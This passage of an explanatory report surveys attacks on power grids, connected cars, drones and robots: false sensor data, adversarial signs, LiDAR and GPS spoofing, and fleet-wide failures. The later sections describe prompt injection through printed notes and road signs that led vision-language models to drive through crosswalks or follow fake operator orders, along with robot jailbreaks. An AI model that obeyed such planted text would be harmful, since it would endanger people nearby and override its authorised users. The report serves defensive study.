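*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) applies a related idea to fleets of small energy devices. It trains a model to make small changes to the inverters' power output, and rewards the model when a statistical test then detects an attack. Modern inverters already let outside software read their measurements and change their settings, so the method should not require new hardware, though the same access would be useful to an attacker.

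### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

A controller that detects false readings must still work out the system's true state to keep it running. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a limit on when this is possible for systems that follow known linear equations. If an attacker can make half or more of the sensors report anything, and the defender does not know which sensors are affected, no method can recover the true state in every case.

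Two different situations can produce identical sensor data. Suppose there are four sensors. In one case, the true state is A and the attacker makes two sensors report the values for state B. In the other, the true state is B and the attacker makes the other two sensors report the values for A. The defender receives the same four readings in both cases and cannot tell which state is real. The defender can be certain of recovering the true state despite *q* false sensors only if every pair of states gives different readings on more than 2*q* sensors at some point during the observation.

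With the three meters on the two power lines, the defender can recover from one false reading but not from two. If the attacker raises only the third reading, the first two still agree on about 100 megawatts, so the defender can discard the third. If the attacker raises the first reading by 0.5 and the third by 1.0, those two agree on about 150 megawatts and the accurate second meter looks broken. The residual test still raises an alarm, but an operator who discards the reading that disagrees with the others will discard the only correct one.

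Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all linear systems reach the limit, so they tolerate any number of false sensors below half. "Almost all" here means that a system chosen at random would reach the limit with probability one. Power grids are not random, because each meter responds only to nearby parts of the network. In the test grid with 1,122 meters, one state variable affects only four readings, so a single set of readings guarantees recovery from at most one false meter, compared with the 560 that the general limit would allow.

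A more sophisticated controller cannot avoid the problem. Fawzi and colleagues showed that, broadly, if any controller can keep a system stable despite false sensor readings, it is also possible to recover the system's state. Their model leaves out ordinary measurement noise. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) includes it, and with noise a defender can at best get an estimate close to the truth. Identifying which sensors are giving false readings can also take an impractical amount of computation, and the faster method that Fawzi and colleagues propose works only under stricter conditions.

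The limit counts sensors, but a single vulnerability that more than half of them share may be enough to cross it.

### Misleading learned forecasters and controllers

When a learned model makes the decisions, an attacker can look for false inputs that exploit its weaknesses. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested such attacks in simulation on models for power grids.

A controller that copes with ordinary sensor errors may still be vulnerable to an attack. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) simulated a learned controller on the layout of a real local grid. The controller reduced the total size of breaches of the grid's operating limits by 98.9%, and random measurement noise made almost no difference. The researchers did not test it against inputs chosen by an attacker.

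*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) compared random sensor faults with deliberate attacks on a learned agent. The agent relieved overloaded lines on a small test grid over simulated periods of up to 28 days. Under random faults, it mostly kept more than 90% of its normal performance score and survival time, though it had to act more often. It also held up well against an attacker who altered all its inputs slightly at every step. A learned attacker that chose when and where to strike did far more damage, reducing the agent's score, survival time and score per action to below 30% of normal.

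Timing seems to have mattered a great deal, but the learned attacker could also replace readings with zero or a huge number, which a simple plausibility check might catch. The simulation also applied the agent's decisions directly, but in the intended use, a human operator would review them.

Training a model on attacks can help it withstand them. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a model to keep voltages within 5% of normal on a test network with 20 solar installations. Over 50 simulated days, the network had 650 voltage violations without an attack and 5,437 when an attacker with full knowledge of the model falsified its voltage readings. With a version trained on the same kind of attack, there were none. Another version, trained on a weaker attack, still had 257 violations under the stronger one, so the protection depended on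 which attacks the designers had anticipated.

The false readings in that experiment could be wrong by up to 10% of normal voltage, twice the permitted deviation. Operators might notice errors that large. The protection did not reduce the controller's normal performance, but that may not be true of other models. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, cite two studies in which similar training made solar and wind forecasts more robust but less accurate.

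Forecasting models may be easier to reach than controllers because they use data from outside the power company. Kortmann and Cramer attacked a model that predicts German electricity prices from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. Simulated factories used its predictions to choose cheap hours to run. The false inputs pushed the predicted prices towards the opposite of the day's pattern, so that expensive hours looked cheap. When the changes were too small for a person to spot easily, the factories still kept about 90% of what they gained from flexible operation. However, the attack ignored how each factory planned its production, and one that took this into account could cost the factories more.

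A wrong forecast can do more harm when it guides recovery from a blackout. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated a local network that restarts as four separate microgrids, small grids that can run on their own. A learned model predicted demand from 72 hours of data, including weather data, which often comes from outside suppliers. Changing four to eight weather values made the recovery plan fail in three of the four microgrids. In the worst case, 81% of a microgrid's demand went unmet.

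The forecast error behind that worst case was less than 1%. The plan assumed a demand of 2,822 kilowatts and the true figure was 2,844, but the inverters balancing the microgrid could not increase their output fast enough. Errors of that size are common without any attacker, so the plan's thin reserves were as much to blame as the learned model. Chao and colleagues recommend drawing more power from other sources early in the recovery, so that the balancing inverters have spare capacity.

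## Autonomous vehicles: one flaw shared by a whole fleet

False readings on a power grid mislead one control room, but a robotaxi company runs the same software in hundreds or thousands of cars, so an input that misleads one car may mislead the rest.

Sharing software changes the timing of failures more than their number. If 1,000 human drivers each make a serious mistake on one day in a thousand, independently of one another, then on average one driver makes a mistake each day, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is about one in ten million. If 1,000 cars instead share software that fails in a condition that arises one day in a thousand, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 cars fail together about once every three years, which is called a common-mode failure.

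Real fleets are less extreme, because cars on different streets meet different conditions. Human drivers also share some hazards, such as black ice. But an attacker who finds the shared flaw does not have to wait three years for the right conditions. The company can fix the flaw in every car with one update, which nobody can do for 1,000 human drivers.

### From the touch screen to the brakes

Dozens of small computers run a modern car's engine, brakes, steering and dashboard. They exchange messages over an internal network, usually a CAN bus. A traditional CAN bus does not authenticate messages, so the brake computer cannot check where a command came from. An attacker who takes over one computer on the network may therefore be able to command others. The touch-screen system is an attractive first target because it also connects to systems outside the car.

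By 2015 several researchers had controlled parts of a car with forged messages, but critics objected that an attacker would need physical access. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) answered them by describing a remote attack on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which had ordinary automation and no learned model in control. The Jeep's touch-screen system accepted connections over Sprint's mobile network, according to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws. The two researchers used that system to reach the car's internal network. While a Wired journalist was driving, they cut the transmission and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch (Scientific American, *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*).

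Other models had the same touch-screen system, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015). Autoblog (2015) reported that owners had to install the software fix themselves or visit a dealer. A year later, Miller and Valasek made a moving Jeep's steering wheel turn 180 degrees. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) noted that the two used a car without the fix and that the attack would be extremely difficult in practice.

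Carmakers can now fix software flaws in many cars over the air. When researchers at the Chinese company Tencent remotely braked a Tesla in 2016, Tesla sent out a fix within about ten days. This update channel is probably the most valuable target in the whole system, because an attacker who controlled the update server and the keys that sign its software could change how every car in the fleet brakes. No such attack on a car fleet is publicly known.

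### Flaws in servers, apps and add-ons

Researchers now find many of the serious flaws outside the car. Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) describes a Swedish study of 413 vulnerabilities in car software reported between 2022 and 2024. The share found in phone apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in ten years. The study also found that rival carmakers use the same chips, so one supplier's mistake can expose hundreds of thousands of cars of different brands.

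In November 2024, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw in Subaru's online service that exposed all its connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. Curry explains in *Hacking Subaru* that an attacker who knew only a licence plate could have located, unlocked and started the car. In 2026 the pair found similar flaws at two other carmakers, whose names they withheld. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that the affected cars were in the United States, Canada and Australia. Another researcher, Eaton Zveare, gained similar control through a carmaker's dealer website, according to SecurityWeek.

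In all these cases, the researchers gained the same control that an owner has through an app. That is enough to steal a car or stalk its driver, but none of them reported being able to control the brakes or steering. An attacker who took over a server that distributes driving software, rather than one that only relays an owner's commands, would not be limited in this way.

Flaws inside the car are slower to fix than flaws in a shared server. A security firm in Budapest hacked into a Volkswagen ID.4 over Bluetooth, tracked it, recorded a conversation, and operated the heating and wipers. The attacker has to be nearby, and somebody has to accept the pairing. Volkswagen needed 18 months to begin sending updates to hundreds of thousands of cars, according to Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen*. Cybernews says the two unnamed carmakers fixed their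 servers about two hours after Curry and Shah reported the problem. A server flaw exposes every car at once, but the maker can fix it in one place.

When a dealer adds equipment to a car, there may be nobody responsible for updating it. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* describes a Bluetooth flaw in dealer-installed anti-theft devices that lets thieves unlock at least 2.2 million cars, including Hondas, Toyotas and Fords. The manufacturer released a patch in July 2026, but many owners may not know they have the device. *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the device can do more than open doors, because installers splice it into sensitive wiring, including the ignition and the CAN bus.

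### Altered signs and projected images

An attacker can also change what a car's sensors detect without tampering with its computers. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign. The attack worked on every image taken in the laboratory and on 85% of video frames filmed from a moving car. However, they tested a single classifier on its own, and it was not controlling a car.

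A year later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign reader on the road. The broadest test since then found attacks much less effective. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published attacks, including one from Eykholt's group, and tried to hide signs from four popular car models of 2023 and 2024. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 never worked. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign function, each worked on all three attempts. In the original papers, attacks designed on one AI model had worked on another 52% of the time on average.

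Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the reason. Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after seeing it for one second, and kept it there until they had driven past. This makes real signs harder to hide and fake ones easier to plant. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a stop sign, and stickers defeat each one with a probability of 0.9. The sign stays hidden only if the stickers work all ten times, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A fake sign has to be detected only once, so even if each chance succeeds with a probability of 0.1, the attack works with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

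Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one vulnerable car had memory and the one car without it resisted every attack. The tests were also limited, since the cars moved at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park and the researchers recorded what the dashboard displayed, not whether the car stopped.

Projecting an image is a cheap way to plant a fake sign. In *MobilBye* (2019), a drone projected a speed limit, and a Mobileye camera unit in a moving car read it as 90 km/h on a city street with a limit of 30. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises later experiments in which an image had to appear for only 0.42 seconds to affect a Tesla and 0.125 seconds to affect a Mobileye unit. In one of these experiments, a stop sign hidden in a digital billboard's advertisement made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of the road, according to *bAdvertisement*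 (2022).

A second kind of sensor helps against some of these tricks. If someone projects an image of a pedestrian onto the road, a laser scanner detects nothing solid there. But a scanner is little help with signs because it can't detect what they say. *bAdvertisement* hid a speed limit in a printed lottery advertisement on the back of a car, and a scanner would only have confirmed that the surface was real. A digital map of speed limits would be a better check.

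### False echoes

Laser scanners, or LiDAR, also have weaknesses. They fire pulses of infrared light and time the echoes. If an echo returns after time *t*, the scanner places an object at distance *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. This assumes that the light travelled in a straight line and that the scanner sent it.

A mirror breaks the first assumption. If a mirror eight metres away reflects the pulse onto a wall five metres from the mirror, the scanner registers an object 13 metres ahead, behind the mirror, where the road may be empty. A mirror at another angle hides a real obstacle by sending the pulse away from it. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tried both with mirrors costing about $60. On a real vehicle running Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, the false echoes caused emergency braking.

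An attacker with a laser can break the second assumption. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a device that finds a car's scanner from 110 metres away and keeps a laser pointed at it (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). Earlier attacks had worked from at most 15 metres away, and on cars moving at 5 km/h or less. The new device hid an object from a car travelling at 60 km/h at least 96% of the time, until the car was 20 metres away, which the researchers take as its braking distance. The device had to keep the laser on target for 5.4 seconds, while the car travelled 90 metres.

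Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle that Autoware was driving, and it crashed into a mock car it had failed to detect. According to their project page, they ran that test at only 5 km/h to protect the equipment. They have therefore not demonstrated the attack on a complete driving system at high speed, only each condition separately.

Laser attacks can also shift a car's estimate of where it is. The attack in *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane, in three popular positioning methods. False satellite signals can also cause position errors, and drones depend on satellite positioning more than cars do.

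### What combining sensors changes

Most driverless taxis combine cameras, laser scanners and radar. How well this protects against attacks depends on how the software resolves disagreements between sensors. If the car brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool every sensor to hide a real obstacle, but only one sensor to create a phantom. If the car brakes only when all the sensors detect an obstacle, the reverse is true. With three sensors, the software can follow the majority, which tolerates one false sensor, consistent with the limit Fawzi and colleagues proved. In practice, a learned model often combines the readings, and an attacker may succeed by fooling whichever sensor the model weights most heavily.

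*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, concludes that combining sensors makes attacks on a single sensor considerably harder but does not guarantee protection. It lists 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, only four of which researchers had tested against combined sensors. A complete driving system also filters out some errors that an isolated model does not. It may ignore an object that appears in a single frame, and a phantom object usually has to be close to the car to cause hard braking, where it is hardest to fake. A high success rate against an isolated model is therefore weak evidence that an attack would cause a crash.

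Newer driving software may lose some of this protection. Some developers are experimenting with vision-language models, which interpret images and text together and can therefore treat an attacker's sign as an instruction, a form of prompt injection. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes experiments at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which a sign reading "Proceed" led a model to drive through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The attack worked with yellow letters on a darker green but failed with black letters on neon green. The researchers used simulations and a miniature car, and no robotaxi is known to have followed such a sign. *Beyond Crash* (2026) examines an attack that displays patterns on another vehicle to lead a camera-driven car to a place the attacker chooses. Its physical tests also used a small model car.

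### The San Francisco stoppage

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car requested confirmation from a remote employee that it was safe to go, and waited for the reply.

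According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon but caused few problems for hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo says that ordinary traffic caused some of these stops, and that more than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on.

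SFCTA, the county transportation authority, is more critical. It reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. (SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.) Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

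No attacker was involved, and the cars' driving software mostly worked as designed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure". The cars shared a rule for when to ask for help, a limited number of people to give it, and the mobile networks, which the blackout also disrupted, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

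A shared help desk can fail suddenly when requests increase. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per car, so this example assumes 20 employees who each need 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each of 829 cars asks for help after every 30 minutes of driving, about 27 requests arrive per minute and hardly anyone waits. If each asks after every 15 minutes, the staff cannot keep up, and a car waits about five minutes each time, long enough to block a junction.

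Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

When one autonomous car meets a situation it can't handle, stopping is usually sensible, because other drivers can go around it and a stationary car rarely hurts anyone. But when hundreds of cars stop in the same district, they block the ways around one another and the routes that ambulances need. This blockage is most dangerous during an earthquake or a large fire, when people must leave quickly and the networks are likely to be down. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly.

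An attacker might be able to exploit the same behaviour without taking control of any car, by flooding the help desk with requests or cutting the cars' connection to it. Waymo's product director explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also now notify the whole fleet of an outage, so that cars at dark signals do not need to contact the help desk. This removes the bottleneck, but someone who forged the outage message could make cars across a city skip that precaution, although they would still treat dark signals as four-way stops.

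### The Wuhan stoppage

A purer case of common-mode failure followed on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan in central China. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt. Some passengers reportedly spent nearly two hours in their cars.

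*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response of stopping where they were, and that other vehicles hit some of them from behind. If so, the safety response caused the collisions. But neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). This explanation therefore remains unconfirmed, and there is no public evidence of an attack.

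### Rules for connected cars

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is UN Regulation 155, which took effect in 2021. A carmaker must show an approval authority that it manages cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers and from its own servers. It must also test each type of vehicle, monitor for attacks, respond to them and report at least once a year. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates. The European Union has required compliance for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan there in 2024 because the model's older electronics did not comply.

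Regulation 155 requires carmakers to look for flaws and deal with them. It does not require proof that a car has none, and it sets no limit on how many cars may depend on one server or supplier. The United States and Canada do not apply it. They rely mainly on voluntary guidance and recalls.

American restrictions focus instead on who supplies the technology. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans connected passenger cars whose communication or automated-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. The software ban begins with model year 2027, and the ban on communication hardware with model year 2030. Also from model year 2027, carmakers with sufficiently close ties to either country may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there. The rule addresses the danger of a foreign government ordering a supplier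 to send a harmful update. It would not have prevented the Jeep takeover or the flaw in Subaru's service, both of which came from ordinary mistakes.

China is preparing a rule to address the dependence on remote support that reportedly stopped the cars in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网科技, drafters finished a mandatory national standard in June 2026 and submitted it for approval. It would require an automated car to rely on its own onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Finding room for a hundred cars to pull over at once would still be much harder than finding it for one.

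## Robots and drones: who is giving the commands

A robotaxi's passenger picks a destination and the company's software drives there. Many robots and drones take much more detailed orders, often by radio or through an app, so an attacker who can imitate the owner can control them directly. Command authenticity means a machine can distinguish its owner's orders from anyone else's.

A machine usually checks that an order came from its owner's controller by using a secret key that only the two of them hold. The controller uses the key, the order and a running count to calculate a short tag, which it sends with the order. The machine repeats the calculation and rejects the order if the tags differ. Someone who guesses a 128-bit tag has one chance in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, of getting it right. The count lets the machine reject a genuine order that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

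This method protects orders that arrive as messages. But a drone also steers by satellite signals that others can fake, and a robot run by a language model may treat a note on a table as an order.

### Jamming and hijacking

Jamming drowns out a radio link with noise, so the owner's orders do not get through. Hijacking replaces those orders with the attacker's. Encryption, which in practice usually includes authentication tags, prevents hijacking as long as the key stays secret. Makers do not always use it, and in 2016 the security researcher Nils Rodday showed he could hijack a professional police drone because one of its radio links was unencrypted.

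Encryption does not prevent jamming, which uses radio noise to stop the operator's orders from getting through to the drone. The jammer often has the advantage of being closer to the drone, since a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is two kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres from it, the noise arrives 100 times stronger than the orders. Hopping among 100 channels in a secret pattern cancels that advantage, because the jammer must spread its power over all of them, but a stronger or closer jammer can still block the link.

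A drone that loses its link usually hovers, lands or flies home. An attacker can exploit this by jamming the link and then falsifying the satellite signals that guide the drone home. Gaur, in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, reports that militaries are responding with AI that lets drones navigate and select targets without a radio link. Such a drone has no link to jam or hijack, but its owner cannot call it back. Some drones in Ukraine instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control but limits their range.

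A flaw in the software that reads the messages can let an attacker in without the key, which is one reason DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded drone software with mathematically proved properties. Messages inside a robot need protection too. Many robots use ROS 2, an open-source framework that passes sensor readings and commands between programs. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, notes that it commonly runs without authentication, so an intruder on the robot's network can forge either. Turning on authentication would prevent this, unless the intruder has taken over a program that already holds a key.

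### How false satellite signals steer a vehicle

An attacker can also steer a drone or ship without sending it commands, by giving its autopilot a false position. Engineers call this kind of false-data attack spoofing.

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver measures how long the signals took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from each satellite. It needs at least four satellites because it must calculate its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance by 300 metres. The signals are very weak after travelling about 20,000 kilometres, so a small transmitter nearby can overpower them. The format of the civilian signals is also public.

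A careful attacker first broadcasts copies of the navigation signals that match the real ones at the vehicle's location, then raises the power until the receiver follows the copies, and then slowly shifts their timing. The false timings all correspond to a single false position, so the receiver's consistency check detects no error, just as a power grid's check misses false meter readings that fit its equations.

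If the attacker adds an error *d* to the reported position, the autopilot steers to keep the reported position on the planned route, which puts the vehicle's true position off the route by −*d*. If *d* grows eastward by half a metre per second, after ten minutes a ship is 300 metres too far west, while its display shows it on course.

Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this on two real vehicles with ordinary autopilots. In 2012 they took part in government tests at White Sands Missile Range, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*, from WNCG, a research centre at the university. They made a hovering drone's receiver report that the drone was rising, so the autopilot made it descend. The Radionavigation Lab's *RNL GPS Spoofing Retrospective* (2026) says the drone cost $80,000 and plummeted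 to the ground.

The following June, the team was invited aboard a yacht travelling from Monaco to Rhodes, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013). False signals led the yacht off course without triggering an alarm or any visible change on its monitors. Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* reports that it strayed hundreds of yards, while the Radionavigation Lab reports a mile.

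Iran claimed to have used the same technique to capture a secret CIA drone in 2011. The American government never explained how it lost the drone, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

### Interference with ships and aircraft

Jamming and spoofing are now common near war zones, mainly because militaries use them against drones and missiles, but civilian ships and aircraft receive the same signals. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region, according to *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). Some ships falsely appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. Ships broadcast their positions to avoid collisions, so a false position on one ship can also mislead others.

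Spoofing can also send a weapon to the wrong country. Antena 3's *Bruiaj masiv al GPS-ului de-a lungul întregului Flanc Estic al NATO* (2026) reports that Russian transmitters in Kaliningrad can make Ukrainian attack drones miscalculate their position and stray towards the Baltic states and Finland.

Backup systems can prevent serious harm. On 9 November 2026, aircraft over the Netherlands and its neighbours lost reliable satellite positioning for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports around 50 affected aircraft, while UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) reports about 80. Seven aircraft were approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and all landed safely using other navigation methods. Dutch air traffic controllers considered jamming the likely cause. Russian ships were in the wider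 area, but nobody has established where the signal came from.

### Checking a position

Satellites can sign their messages digitally so that receivers can reject fake navigation data. Europe's Galileo system has offered this to civilian users since 2025. An attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them a moment later. The signature remains valid, but the delay changes the position the receiver calculates. Signatures also don't prevent jamming.

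A receiver with several antennas can detect false signals by checking which direction they come from. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single transmitter sends all its false signals from one direction. IEEE Spectrum reported that Mark Psiaki tested such a detector on the same yacht in 2014, and it alerted the crew to an attack by Humphreys' group. Such a detector can show that a position is false, but the crew needs another way to find the true one.

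Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software adds up the movements from a known starting point. Small errors add up too, so a constant acceleration error *b* produces a position error of *bt*²/2 after time *t*. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, which is plausible for a cheap drone, the position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. An attacker who shifts the position given by satellite navigation more slowly than this may escape detection, because the software allows for that much disagreement between the satellite and inertial positions.

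Visual navigation, which matches the camera's view to a stored map, does not build up errors this way. It works poorly in fog, over open water and where snow has changed the landscape. A drone that uses several of these methods is much harder to mislead than one that relies on satellites alone, but each method adds weight and cost.

### Notes and signs that robots obey

Some robots now use a vision-language model as a planner. The model takes the owner's order and a camera image and writes a plan for a conventional controller to carry out. Because the same model reads the order and any text in the image, a written note in view of the camera can work as a prompt injection.

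Text placed in a robot's surroundings can misdirect it even if its camera works perfectly. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes such text from the channel an authorised user gives orders through. It argues that a robot must determine what a piece of text is allowed to change, as well as what it means. Even a harmless sentence on a wall should not override the authorised user's order.

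Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested whether printed notes could mislead AI models planning a robot arm's actions. The task was to put fruit in the correct basket. The researchers placed notes on the table, photographed the scene and asked three models for a plan, but the arm did not move. Across 1,800 attack trials per model, the notes succeeded 27% of the time against GPT-4o, 29% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% against Qwen3-VL-32B.

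Notes that claimed to come from an operator, a control system or a safety authority worked 57 to 80% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers phrased the owner's order, while notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked. Spelling out the sorting rule in the order made both models more vulnerable, apparently because it gave the notes a rule to replace. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had not simply misread the scene.

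Signs succeed more often when attackers optimise them against a particular model. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes the Santa Cruz experiments, in which a "Proceed" sign misled a driving model, and also reports tests on simulated drones. In one test, a drone had to choose between two rooftops for landing. Without an attack, it always landed on the clear roof, but when a sign declared the roof with debris safe, it landed there in 92% of runs.

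In the test with a small real car, researchers put another vehicle in its path and scored each model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera. Printed signs made GPT-4o decide to drive on in 88 to 93% of cases, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL, an open model, decided to drive on in 42 to 54% of cases with a sign and 17% without one. GPT-4o's output sometimes mentioned that the car could crash but still instructed it to proceed.

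These experiments mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones. Size alone does not seem to protect a model. Dorzhiev planted instructions on a simulated wheeled robot and found that a model with 70 billion parameters followed them in all 300 runs, while one with 8 billion always resisted the plainest of the three wordings but not the other two. Spoken instructions also worked, even when speech recognition garbled some of the words.

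One misled robot can affect others if they share a planner. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) simulated a team of kitchen robots in which GPT-4o-mini chose every robot's next action in a single step. Text planted in one robot's observations changed what its teammates did. Planning for each robot separately reduced harmful actions but did not eliminate them. The researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so the attack success rates are an upper bound.

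### Why robots cannot ignore every sign

In the robot-arm experiments, simple defences worked well. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut successful attacks by 75 to 100%, depending on the model. Calling the same model again to check the plan cut them by 85 to 100%. Covering all the text before the model received the image stopped every attack, but Samarakoon and colleagues point out that this could prevent a robot from reading medicine labels or warehouse shelves.

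Some signs also carry warnings that should override the owner's order. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models on both helpful and misleading text. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions but also followed only 3.7% of the helpful ones. They also tested a real robot arm run by GPT-4o, but only in single demonstrations, which give no success rate. The arm ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint on a toy in one demonstration, and refused a legitimate request in another because of a phrase in a nearby artwork.

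The proposed solution divides the work into three steps: listing any text or symbols in the scene, judging whether they are legitimate warnings, and making the plan. On an image-editing task with GPT-4o, misleading text succeeded less than 6% of the time, and at least 80% of the helpful instructions were preserved. The solution was much weaker when an attacker with full access to another model added calculated noise to the image, which still succeeded in 34 to 56% of cases. Three model calls may also take too long for a moving car.

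Filters that look for suspicious wording have a similar weakness. One that Dorzhiev tested stopped every known attack but missed 58 of 570 attempts that used disguised wording.

Requiring a digital signature on every instruction would work in a private home, where the robot can have a list of trusted people, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues give the example of a road worker who holds up a sign to direct traffic. The worker has no key that a car could check, but the car should usually obey. They conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation.

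### Harmful requests from authorised users

A robot may also have to refuse orders that come through the proper channel. *Jailbreaking* a language model means wording a request so that the model does something it would normally refuse to do. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) did this with a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a self-driving model. The attacks succeeded every time, according to Dorzhiev, but the sample size was only five.

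A robot that agrees to a harmful request may still fail to carry it out, because it can't reach the object or a collision check stops it. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026), a real robot arm run by GPT-4o accepted 18 of 20 hostile requests and completed 12 of them. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* warns that studies overstate the physical danger when they count every failure to refuse as a successful attack.

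### The Unitree flaws

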